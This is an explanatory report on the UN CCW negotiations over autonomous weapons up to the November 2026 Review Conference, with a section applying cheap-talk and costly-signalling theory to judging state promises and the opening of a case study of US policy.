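# What states say and what they build: diplomatic positions and national programs in the autonomous weapons talks

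## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and what they have produced

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Supporters of new rules want a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest. Opponents say that international humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, already covers them. Twelve years of talks have produced two main results, both in 2026. In September, governments agreed on a text about what the weapons are and how the law applies to them. In November, they decided to spend two more years drafting an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding.

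Many of the governments taking part in the Geneva talks also fund, buy or field autonomous weapons. Outsiders can therefore compare what a state's diplomats say with what its defense ministry pays for, which is rarely so easy in diplomacy. The same governments now make promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, but the comparison is harder there because there is much less hardware to count.

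### A treaty that moves only by consensus

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the rules on weapons are in five protocols that states join separately. Protocol I bans weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, and Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons. Protocol IV, of 1995, bans lasers designed to blind, and campaigners like to cite it because states agreed on it before armies had put such lasers to wide use. Protocol V, of 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says the CCW last produced a new law regulating weapons 30 years earlier. That is accurate if Protocol V is excluded because it concerns debris more than weapons.

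A "binding instrument" is a text that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, unlike a political declaration or a set of voluntary norms. Most delegates who use the term have a sixth protocol in mind.

The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes if nobody objects. A single delegation can therefore block a proposal by objecting to its substance or to the procedure. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the opening of the last expert session, records Russia's conditional acceptance of the rules of procedure. The Russian delegate said the acceptance would become void if non-governmental organizations politicized the work or accused states. In November, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organizers to cancel some formal meetings of the conference that was to decide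 the next step.

Human Rights Watch (2022) gave four reasons why the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty: its reliance on consensus, the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to the participation of outside groups. The argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the heavily armed states in the talks. Campaigners took the negotiations on land mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW and got strong treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. ThePrint noted in March 2026 that several European states had recently left the land mine treaty because of Russian threats.

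Negotiations inside the CCW can also start without unanimity. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition for a treaty, pointed out that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol. A majority is 65 states, but it could only open the conference, where delegates would, by CCW custom, again decide by consensus.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

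The Geneva talks concern weapons that can attack without a person making the final decision. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, however advanced the aircraft, because a person watching the video feed chooses the target and fires. Software that sifts through imagery or intercepted calls and recommends targets to an officer also falls outside it. The officer may approve a recommendation in seconds and with little thought, which worries critics, but a person still has to approve it before an attack.

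Loitering munitions are harder to classify. They are expendable armed drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Some models need an operator to pick the target, while others can find and strike one themselves. A single model may offer both modes, so the same drone can be an autonomous weapon or a guided missile, depending on the setting. Navies have also used shipboard guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles for over forty years, and few people want to ban them. A broad definition of autonomous weapons covers both these guns and loitering munitions. Some states prefer a much narrower definition that would cover hardly any existing weapon, which would let them renounce autonomous weapons while giving up very little.

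The other contested term is human control. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The drafts in Geneva used a looser phrase, "context appropriate human judgment and control", which ThePrint described as a measure to keep weapons that pick their own targets within humanitarian law. "Context appropriate" means the amount of control depends on the setting, so a gun that defends a ship in open water may need less supervision than a drone over a town. People can exercise control before an attack, by limiting the types of target and where and when the weapon operates, or during it, by keeping the ability to call it off.

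Most treaty proposals have two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law or that people cannot control, and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. That would rule out many more weapons, though those aimed at radar stations or tanks could still be allowed.

### From expert meetings to a rolling text

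The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings took place between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 and, despite its name, is open to all of them.

In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles. States affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should examine new weapons for legality before adopting them. They also agreed not to think of the weapons as people and not to hamper civilian uses of the technology. The principles added little to states' existing obligations, which must have made them easier to accept.

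An attempt to go further failed in December 2021. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, reported that a small group of states including Britain, the United States, India and Russia used the consensus rule to block progress toward regulation on the last day of the Group's meeting. By then 66 countries had explicitly called for a binding instrument. The Group sent no recommendation on future work to the Sixth Review Conference, which opened days later. The parties hold review conferences about every five years and make their larger decisions there. The conference told the Group to continue its work and "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022).

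In November 2023 the parties gave the Group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and asked it to report to the next review conference in 2026. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" made the mandate possible, because it let states that wanted a treaty work on its contents while opponents could say they had not agreed to one. A month earlier the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for new law, and the Secretary-General had given 2026 as the deadline. By March 2026 the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was saying publicly that states would realistically miss that deadline.

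In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a single draft he compiled from states' proposals in 2024 and revised after each round of talks. He later credited it with moving delegations away from political positioning and toward legal, military and technical detail. Over three years the Group spent 30 days on it in formal meetings and held many more informal consultations in between. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later more than 70 states had taken that position.

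None of this committed any state yet. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore still object to the draft until the final night.

### The set of elements of September 2026

The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On Friday evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight and still count as the same day. The Group then adopted its report by consensus. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements.

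In den Bosch summarized the contents a week later to a committee preparing the review conference, in a session covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements first characterize lethal autonomous weapon systems, then affirm that humanitarian law applies and list related prohibitions and restrictions. They require human judgment and control so that use of the weapons complies with the law, and specify how people are to exercise it. Other measures reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

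The UN produces its online transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. In the transcript for this session, the chair says "controlling human judgment" where he plainly meant "control and human judgment". Any wording quoted from the transcripts is therefore provisional.

The characterization in paragraph 25 of the report matters most for comparing what states say with what they build. Before the adoption, the chair explained how he understood it, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. He said the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. A system's purpose or primary function does not determine whether it falls in the category, and the Group had considered but not adopted proposals to define the weapons that way. A loitering munition that can identify, select and engage a target alone is therefore in the category, even if its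 manufacturer describes it as a weapon for operators who choose their own targets.

The chair then addressed an exception for a "specific group of targets". The exception applies when the people planning the attack have determined the group themselves, for example when a commander identifies a particular column of vehicles and sends a munition that picks among them. If the commander instead tells the munition to attack tanks, and it identifies which objects in the area are tanks, the machine is selecting targets within a category and the weapon stays inside the characterization. Without this reading, the exception could have removed much of what the rule covers, since every autonomous weapon has some list of things it looks for. The reading is still only the chair's recorded understanding, however, and he called the paragraph itself a "working characterization".

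The elements also have no legal force. The Group asked the review conference to endorse them without prejudice to later discussions, and Turkey recorded its understanding that they create no new obligations.

### What states cut in the last week

In August the ICRC had been fairly content with the draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) credits it with capturing "much of the substance" of three years of discussion. The text that emerged on 5 September was thinner. According to Human Rights Watch, it no longer contained:

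- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability and reliability, which concern whether a weapon does what its users expect and does so every time;
- references to explainability and traceability, which concern whether anyone can find out why it chose a target and reconstruct the event afterward.

The scope also narrowed from all of international law to humanitarian law only. This excluded human rights law, which governs policing and much else outside the battlefield.

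The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revision without the former paragraph 34. He explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it is treaty language. Replacing it with "should" would have risked weakening duties that states already have, so he took the paragraph out and suggested that it might return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss. Austria mentioned that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, so some of the missing language on development probably went with it.

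Other cuts came even later. The draft still mentioned reliability that same Thursday, a day and a half before the end, when the Armenian delegate welcomed its safeguards "concerning reliability and bias". Months earlier, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the sessions, had noted complaints that a previous version left out agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

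It is less clear which states insisted on the deletions than what was deleted. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but it does not attribute each deletion to a country. Austria complained to the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had brought forward fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. In the open meeting on 3 September, Russia asked for further fine-tuning and the United States wanted the legal principles stated accurately, which was mild language by either state's standards. Much of the bargaining left no public transcript, and the chair had moved the central paragraphs, on the role of the human, to an informal session that evening.

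### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. In September Austria had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted binding law. They asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty in a single year, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny.

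The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words, without a commitment to binding rules. Around 100 countries had backed such rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. The delegates approved a draft final document, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, under which the Group of Governmental Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, Jurist reported. Whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework is to be decided after the drafting.

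The Guardian quoted the mandate's operative words as "to elaborate by consensus". The Group is now to elaborate the instrument itself, a modest advance on its earlier mandates, which were to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023. The seven states wanted the mandate to say "negotiate" and to state that the result would be law. Any state that objected to that wording in November 2026 can object again in 2028.

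Judgments of the outcome differed. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. A diplomat from a country that favors new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right.

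Counts of the states that want a treaty vary with the standard used. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was published by the campaign Stop Killer Robots at the midpoint of the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting *or open to* negotiating one, a looser standard than the headline's. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards 2026), in Newsweek, gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130. Human Rights Watch gave the strictest figure after the September session, reporting that 76 states were ready to start negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are more than the 65 parties needed to have a negotiating conference convened under Article 8.

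### Votes in New York and summits on military AI

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it can record disagreements between states that the consensus rule in Geneva conceals. It has adopted a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
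|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | – |

The committee figures for 2023 and 2025 are from Stop Killer Robots (2023, 2025), and the latest figures are from the same group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the states that voted against or abstained that year. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the number of yes votes in the Assembly for 2023 and 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the official count for that year.

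Small differences between the committee and Assembly votes mean little, because some delegations miss one of them. The change in 2025 matters more, as votes against doubled from three to six and abstentions fell by half. The 164 votes in favor that year should not be read as support for a treaty. The resolution called for completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". By the following September, fewer than half as many states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the text.

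Governments have also met outside the UN, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits cover every military use of AI, including software that recommends targets, and aim only for voluntary principles. The first, in The Hague in 2023, issued a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed its nonbinding declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China signed.

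## How to tell an empty statement from a costly one

A government that signs a nonbinding declaration or votes for a General Assembly resolution gives up almost nothing, and loses little more if it later ignores the text. The same is true of most of what delegates say in Geneva. Economists and political scientists call such statements "cheap talk" and have long studied what a listener can learn from them. Many are less dismissive of these statements than the term suggests. What a listener can learn depends mostly on what the speaker wants the listener to believe and on what an insincere speaker would have said in the same situation.

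### Cheap talk and the speaker's bias

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make, and later go back on, without losing anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A speaker knows something that a listener does not, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The speaker can say anything, and its only reason to tell the truth is that a misinformed listener may do something that neither of them wants.

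Wolitzky (2024) works through a version with simple numbers in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT. The speaker's private knowledge is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the Geneva talks, *t* can stand for how restrained a state really is about autonomous weapons, from 0 for a state that will field whatever it can build to 1 for a state that will field none. The other governments choose a level of trust, *a*, and want it to equal *t*. The speaker wants a little more trust than it deserves, *t* + *b*. The others lose (*t* − *a*)² and the speaker loses (*t* + *b* − *a*)², so each side loses more the further *a* is from the level it wants.

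For a state speaking in Geneva, the bias *b* is the gap between how restrained the state is and how restrained it would like to seem. Most states have some reason to want a gap, because a reputation for restraint reduces pressure from campaigners and may lead rivals to arm more slowly. But few would want an unlimited gap, because a government that everyone believes will never field the weapons loses some of its power to deter. The bias can also differ among the audiences for the same speech, which include rivals, allies, arms buyers and voters.

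With any bias at all, exact honesty breaks down. Let *b* be 1/10. If the other governments took every claim at face value, a state at 0.5 would claim 0.6. If they learned to subtract 0.1, it would claim 0.7, and so on. Vague statements can survive, however. Suppose that states use only two phrases, "we are restrained" and "we keep our options open", with the dividing line at some point *x*. Governments that hear the less restrained phrase know only that *t* lies between 0 and *x*, so they respond with the midpoint, *x*/2. To the other phrase they respond with (1 + *x*)/2. A state exactly on the line must have no preference between the phrases, which means that the trust it would like has to fall halfway between the two responses:

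*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], and therefore *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

At a bias of 1/10, the line falls at 0.3 and the two responses are 0.15 and 0.65. A state at 0.2 would like a trust level of 0.3. Exaggerating would get it 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it tells the truth.

A third phrase will not fit. In Wolitzky's solution, each dividing point follows from the two before it by the rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = 2*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*, so three intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if the bias *b* is below 1/12. Two intervals need a bias below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, the dividing line drops to zero, so every state uses the same phrase and nobody learns anything from it.

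At a bias of 1/10, having two phrases rather than none still cuts the listener's average squared error by 63 percent. The listener learns more from the admission, which covers the range from 0 to 0.3, than from the claim of restraint, which covers 0.3 to 1. In Geneva, this is a reason to pay more attention to objections than to endorsements. Nearly every delegation gains by looking cooperative, so one that publicly refuses a particular word has accepted a small loss to keep it out.

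A comparison can also be informative when a plain claim is not. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for either good alone. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, a state that wants credit for restraint in general may still reveal which of two limits it would find easier to accept. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, because a seller with even a slight private reason to prefer selling one good would start to slant the advice. States usually have such reasons, so the same doubt applies to their comparisons.

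### When a listener can believe free words

If a listener ignores everything a speaker says, the speaker may as well babble, and neither has any reason to change. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept that this is logically possible but find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that in practice people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

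Suppose a job applicant called Sally knows her own ability but the firm does not. If she would be miserable in a job that is too hard or too easy for her, she will tell the truth, and the firm can believe her. If the harder job pays more and nobody can check her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. Two navies that both fear an accidental clash are in the first situation when they tell each other how their automatic guns react to approaching aircraft, because both benefit from telling the truth.

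Promises about future conduct are harder to believe than statements of fact. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to them. A promise is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if the speaker has an incentive to keep it once the listener believes it. If you hope to eat with a friend, telling them "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests.

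A promise in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack off. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner gets more by slacking whatever the other does, so a partner who promises to work hard has no reason to keep the promise. Each also wants the other to work hard regardless of their own plans, so honest and dishonest partners would make the same promise.

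In a stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. The promise "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does better by joining in. It is not self-signaling, because a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also gains if the other hunts the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise gives the other hunter no reason to believe it. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talking would help a good deal in getting both to hunt the stag.

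Much of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If an army gains from having the weapons whatever its rivals do, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and declarations cannot help. If governments would prefer that nobody had the weapons, and mainly fear being the only one without them, it is closer to a stag hunt, and declarations may help a little. Observers cannot tell which game a government is in from its speeches, because in both it wants the others to hold back.

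### Sinking costs and tying hands

When interests diverge too far for words alone to be credible, a state can make its message costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of doing this. A leader can sink costs by paying up front for something such as a troop mobilization, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later for backing down, typically because voters at home would punish it. Both are costly signals, meaning acts or promises that a state with other intentions would lose too much by copying.

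*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) gives the example of the United States building a nuclear base on an ally's territory to show that it will defend the ally. The construction money can't be recovered whatever happens next, and a government indifferent to the ally would be less willing to spend it. A government can instead tie its hands by announcing publicly that it will never buy a certain weapon and having parliament write the ban into law. The government loses nothing by the announcement as long as it keeps its word, but to buy the weapon later it would have to repeal the ban publicly.

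Real signals usually mix the two. Quek cites Fearon's example of President Clinton preparing to intervene in Haiti. The mobilization was so large that backing down would have been humiliating, and it also cost money.

Quek adds two mechanisms. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of the nuclear base, which he puts at roughly $260 million a year. Reducible costs are paid now but can be recovered if the state does as it said, like a deposit. In his experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installments made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If diplomats react as his subjects did, small gestures such as hosting a workshop on responsible use should persuade hardly anyone.

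Most of this theory concerns threats, where a state wants others to believe that it will fight. A state that promises not to build or use a weapon has to convince others of its restraint, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is systematically harder. Leaders who mean to carry out a threat lose nothing by tying their hands, since the penalty applies only if they back down. By contrast, a state that gives up a weapon becomes more vulnerable to third parties even if its intentions are entirely peaceful. Voters are also less likely to hold leaders to a promise of restraint, because publics tend to punish concessions more than toughness. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders faced a smaller penalty for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat, or no penalty at all.

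A sincere state may never send a costly signal of restraint. Inspection, for example, is an obvious way to prove restraint, but it can expose military secrets. The lack of a costly signal is therefore only weak evidence of bad intentions.

Yoder also warns against reading too much into the good behavior of states that are still gaining power. A weak state cooperates because it has to, and may stop once it no longer has to. The same caution applies to a government that renounces weapons its industry cannot yet make. Its promise may be sincere, but the government has not yet had to give up weapons it could build.

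### The reply to "it is all talk"

Some scholars doubt that statements requiring no sacrifice matter between rivals at all. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "words are cheap, not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary". If he is right, the Geneva transcripts are mostly useless as evidence, and only budgets and deployments count.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) opens with a case that does not fit this view. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, as delicately as possible, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The message was private, so no German leader risked embarrassment at home. Germany gave up nothing by sending it, and it was too vague to count as a commitment. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, and a Russian diplomat later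 said the warning was why Russia dropped the idea of war.

Trager's explanation is that the reply was dangerous to send. A government that comes to see another as hostile can change its alliances, build arms or strike first. The Russians could infer that Germany would not have risked its good relations with them if it had cared little about Austria.

The political scientist Anne Sartori offers a different mechanism, which Trager also discusses. States hesitate to bluff because getting caught would make others less likely to believe them in future disputes. Some scholars doubt that governments carry reputations from one crisis to the next. But *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) presents statistical evidence that they do, finding that a state's past actions are closely connected to whether others start disputes with it later.

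Both arguments justify reading what diplomats say, but they apply to different statements. Trager's mechanism makes unwelcome messages credible. A government that openly refuses a treaty invites criticism and gives its rivals a reason to arm, so others can take the refusal seriously. A government that professes restraint runs no such risk, and an insincere one benefits if others believe it and relax. Sartori's mechanism could make professions of restraint credible too, but only if someone is likely to catch a false one, and the chance of that is modest for a weapon whose autonomy may depend on a software setting.

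Silence is also ambiguous. In Trager's model, a determined state sometimes says nothing to keep its rival from preparing. A delegation that rarely speaks about its own weapons may have none, or it may not want to alert anyone to them.

### How far a statement should move an estimate

Bayes' rule can quantify the difference between a statement that requires no sacrifice and an act that does. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any actual state. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is restrained, meaning that it will keep its weapons within the limits it talks about. Its delegate then says that humans must remain in control of the use of force. Suppose 95 percent of restrained states and 90 percent of unrestrained states would say this.

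In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states like this one, 300 are restrained and 700 are not. Of these, 285 restrained states and 630 others use the phrase, 915 in all. The chance that a state using it is restrained is therefore 285/915, or 31 percent, compared with 30 percent for the whole group, so an observer learns almost nothing from hearing it.

Now suppose the state makes a major sacrifice, such as canceling a weapon it was about to buy, and that 60 percent of restrained states would do this but only 5 percent of the rest. Then 180 restrained states and 35 others would do it, so the estimated probability that the state is restrained rises to 180/215, or 84 percent.

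| What the observer sees | Restrained states (of 300) | Unrestrained states (of 700) | Chance that the state is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the phrase | 285 | 630 | 31% |
| It avoids the phrase | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| It takes the costly act | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| It does not take the act | 120 | 665 | 15% |

The ratio between the two percentages determines how much a phrase should change the estimate. A phrase that nearly every delegation uses has a ratio close to one, so it changes the estimate very little, however solemn it sounds. Repeating the phrase does not change it further, since a delegation that said it last year will say it again this year for the same reasons. Avoiding a phrase that nearly every other delegation uses changes the estimate more, lowering it to 18 percent.

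The last row depends heavily on the assumption that 60 percent of restrained states would carry out a costly act of restraint. If such acts are as unattractive to honest states as Yoder argues, the share would be far lower. At 10 percent, a state that does not act would still have a 29 percent chance of being restrained, barely below the starting probability.

### Hedging and deception

A state hedges when it keeps open the options of both restraint and armament, for example by supporting talks on limits while funding the weapons. It may sincerely prefer a world with strict rules and still want to be ready in case the rules never come. In the stag hunt, a hunter who is unsure whether the other will cooperate has good reason to prepare to hunt rabbits instead.

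A statement is deceptive if it is meant to make others believe something false. A government that says "we will support a ban, and we will develop these weapons until one binds everybody" is hedging openly. If it says "we have no such program" while funding one, it is deceiving. A useful test is whether someone who took the statement literally, and knew the definitions behind it, would be misled about what the state is doing.

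Some cases fall in between. A government may state a narrow definition once, in a working paper, and then use the broad everyday term in speeches. The speeches are accurate under that definition but mislead anyone who hasn't read the paper. Governments also change their minds, so a purchase in 2026 does not prove that a 2018 promise was a lie.

### Promises that match existing plans

A state can keep its promise without giving anything up. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, arguing against scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties, even without much enforcement. Those scholars inferred that punishment matters little and that most violations come from unclear texts or a lack of capacity.

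Downs and his colleagues compared judging treaties by how often states comply to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. A school board member hears few mistakes from an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not noticed that the orchestra switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to sign treaties they can easily keep.

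They measure difficulty by "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties require harsher punishments to enforce. In their model of two countries that cut tariffs from 100 percent, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

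The nuclear agreements of the 1970s were shallow by this standard. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none. The second agreement, SALT II, limited launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat on the "remarkable compatibility" between the limits and what both sides had planned anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and states broke it repeatedly. It allowed aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers up to 33,000 tons, and two American ones were closer to 36,000.

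The same authors acknowledge counterexamples in the treaties that ended the Cold War arms race, which made deep cuts with little formal enforcement. But they doubt the cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the extra weapons was disappearing. This explanation is plausible but convenient, and it shows how hard depth is to measure, because measuring it means estimating what a state would have done without the agreement, usually from its position or its plans at the time.

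Readers can better judge a state's promise about autonomous weapons by checking what the state was planning on the date it made the promise. A promise that humans will approve every nuclear launch is valuable to the world, but if a government never intended anything else, its compliance is little evidence of how it would treat a promise that required it to give up something it wanted.

### Four possible findings

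Any comparison has to begin with what the state actually promised. A ban on use does not cover development, and a pledge by a defense minister may not bind the next one. A call for a treaty is also different from a promise to disarm alone, so a state can campaign for a ban and buy the weapons in the meantime without breaking its word. Once the promise is clear, the comparison with the documented program can end in four ways:

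- Words and program agree. The state is doing what it said it would do, although the promise may have been a shallow one.
- A narrow definition leaves the program outside the promise. The state has broken no commitment, but its promise tells others little about the weapons it is building.
- Words and program conflict. The state has done something that its own statement, read with its own definitions, ruled out. Whether it lied or changed course is a further matter.
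- The evidence is too thin. Public sources do not show what the weapon can do or whether the armed forces have it, and the honest course is to leave the case open.

These findings describe how well a government's statements match its weapons program. How much a statement revealed is a separate question. A government that says it opposes a treaty and then builds the weapons gets the finding "words and program agree". Its statement also revealed more than most of its critics' statements did.

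### What counts as evidence of a program

Evidence of a program means research, purchases or deployment documented in budgets, contracts, official doctrine or well-sourced reporting. A signed contract for a named weapon is strong evidence of a purchase. Doctrine shows what an armed force intends to do, but not whether it can. A manufacturer's brochure shows only what the company wants to sell, and arms companies have an incentive to exaggerate autonomy to interested buyers and play it down to regulators.

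The evidence needed also depends on what the state promised. On the chair's reading of the September 2026 elements, capability decides whether a weapon is in the category, so technical specifications may be enough to classify it, but they are not enough to show that a state broke a promise about use. That requires evidence that the weapon itself chose a target in a real attack, and footage of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether or not an operator picked the truck.

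The amount a state spends also matters. Trager calls arms building perhaps the clearest example of a costly signal, but notes that it reveals little unless the spending is high enough to put off a less determined state. A large production order is much stronger evidence of a state's intentions than a small research grant, which is compatible with almost any intention, including a wish to understand what rivals may be building.

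Drone budgets are the easiest figures to find, but they nearly always overstate autonomy. Most of a typical drone budget can go to remotely piloted aircraft, which do not count as autonomous weapons, and to their cameras, ground stations, spare parts and crews. Even spending labeled "autonomy" may pay for automatic takeoff or for navigation when an enemy jams satellite signals, neither of which involves a decision to attack. A budget line is evidence of an autonomous weapon only if it names a weapon or function that selects targets, or if another source shows that it paid for one.

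Budgets can also understate a program. Target selection is largely software, which a ministry may buy as an upgrade to an old missile or hide in a classified account. Governments also differ greatly in how much they publish. A secretive country may disclose almost no contracts even if its program is larger than that of a country whose detailed public budgets and free press reveal many.

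## The United States: voluntary rules abroad and a growing program at home

The United States holds that the existing law of armed conflict is enough to govern autonomous weapons and that any further norms should be voluntary. It has never promised to do without the weapons. The Pentagon's written policy lets the armed forces develop and field them if senior officials approve, and since 2023 the department has set up a series of organizations to buy drones faster. The department publishes more about its policy and budgets than most militaries, but it does not disclose which autonomous weapons it has approved.

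### Voluntary norms and a change of vote

In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it make a non-binding commitment to review new weapons for legality, test them thoroughly, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 omitted it. More than fifty governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

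The declaration added little to existing US policy, because three weeks before the launch the Pentagon had reissued a directive that already required most of these measures. In the terms of Downs and his colleagues, the commitment was shallow for the United States, though it may have been deeper for endorsers that had no review process of their own. The declaration's present status is unclear. It does not legally bind any endorser, so a new administration can ignore it without withdrawing. The Trump administration did not sign the similar declaration at A Coruña in February 2026.

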